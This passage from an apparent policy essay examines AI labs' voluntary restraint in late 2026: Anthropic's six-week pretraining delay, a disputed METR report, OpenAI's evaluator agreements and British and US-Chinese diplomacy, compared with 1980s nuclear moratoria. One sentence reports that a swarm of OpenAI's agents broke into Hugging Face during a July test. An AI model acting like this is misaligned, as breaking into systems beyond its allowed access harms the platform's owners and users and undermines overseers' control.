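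Liam Byrne, the British MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report in order to see the missing evidence. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report but did not stop Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December and said the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

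Byrne could only make a request. Two weeks earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had listed gaps in British rules, including the lack of legal powers to examine models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims.

Redactions would matter less for the promise not to train large models. METR could report that no run had exceeded the limit and still keep the developer's training methods secret. But a suspicious rival would want to know how METR had reached that conclusion, and the answer might depend on the same secret records.

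### Anthropic's six-week delay

The closest thing to actual restraint came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that were meant to show that Anthropic believed in the laws it was proposing. One was a delay in pretraining the company's next leading model. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous quantity of data. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic moved the start from November to January and shifted more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, which means getting models to behave as intended. The company said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

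Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants other companies to delay their models too.

If METR's estimate is right, six weeks of progress at Anthropic's current speed is worth about twelve weeks at its earlier speed, so the delay may be a larger sacrifice than it looks. Investors did not treat it as a sacrifice, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Share price is a crude measure of sacrifice, and the shares may have risen for other reasons, but an insincere company would also be glad to take a step that investors reward. A rival should therefore draw only a modest conclusion about the company's sincerity from the first six weeks.

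An extension of Anthropic's delay would be better evidence. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the delay could continue if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress on safety and security by January. The Soviet moratorium of 1985 became harder to dismiss each time Gorbachev extended it.

The announcement was also easy to misread. Nolan's headline describes a pause in the release of a model, and so does a question a British MP put to the government that day. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) correctly describes a delay in training. If only the release had been delayed, Anthropic would already have had the model and could have used it privately. Osgood wanted each step to be unambiguous and easy to verify, but the start of pretraining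 is ambiguous and hard to verify from outside a data centre.

The delay is much smaller than the promise in the example. It sets no limit on size, and Amodei wrote that he still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. One of his several reasons was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, a concern that a verified mutual halt would partly address. Another was the great benefit he expects from AI, and inspection would not change that.

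### How competitors and governments have responded

Other companies quickly voiced agreement. Two days after Amodei's September essay, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that leaders of other large AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, had joined the call. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic by giving independent evaluators the same access as employees.

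OpenAI's November agreements fell short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that OpenAI did not mention the pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

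OpenAI partly followed Anthropic in inviting assessors, but it had other reasons to do so and might have invited them even if Anthropic had done nothing. Besides the accord, it had to deal with the aftermath of a test in July, when a swarm of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The delay in training is a better test of reciprocation, because the accord's pledge to use evaluators would not explain a matching delay. In early December it was too soon to know whether anyone would follow.

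Some critics distrusted the call for a slowdown because of who made it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted everyone to slow down. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In 1985, American diplomats said that Soviet moratoria were meant to lock in a Soviet advantage, and Chinese officials could now say the same about an American slowdown.

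His plan for China could strengthen that suspicion, because he wants Washington to seek cooperation with Beijing on safety while keeping its export controls. Osgood, who warned against mixing friendly steps with threats, would probably have advised against this combination. A defender of the controls could answer that they give the United States the time it needs to slow down, but that argument is meant for Washington and would not reassure Beijing.

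The clearest sign of cooperation between the two governments came in September, when the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would reveal little and limit nothing, so it is probably about as much as either side could agree to quickly. Nothing suggests that Beijing meant the hotline as a response to Anthropic, and no Chinese developer is known to have promised a matching delay. A Chinese company would also struggle to respond to a step it could not check.

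Britain has tried to bring in more countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His office proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain would pursue it as G20 president in 2027.

The proposal asks other governments to accept shared rules, and Britain would give up little by making it. Britain's position somewhat resembles that of the six countries, including India and Sweden, that offered to monitor a nuclear test halt in the 1980s. They could provide instruments but could not make Reagan want to stop testing. Britain has the advantage of a government institute that already tests leading models before release, though Beijing may not see a close American ally as neutral.

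The British government has been cautious about Anthropic's delay itself. An MP asked whether the foreign secretary and his American counterparts had discussed the delay or the idea of letting the US government temporarily halt AI development. In a reply of 3 December, published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister mentioned regular talks with Washington and Burnham's call for agreement on four "guardrails", but did not say whether either subject had come up. He added that the institute would publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.
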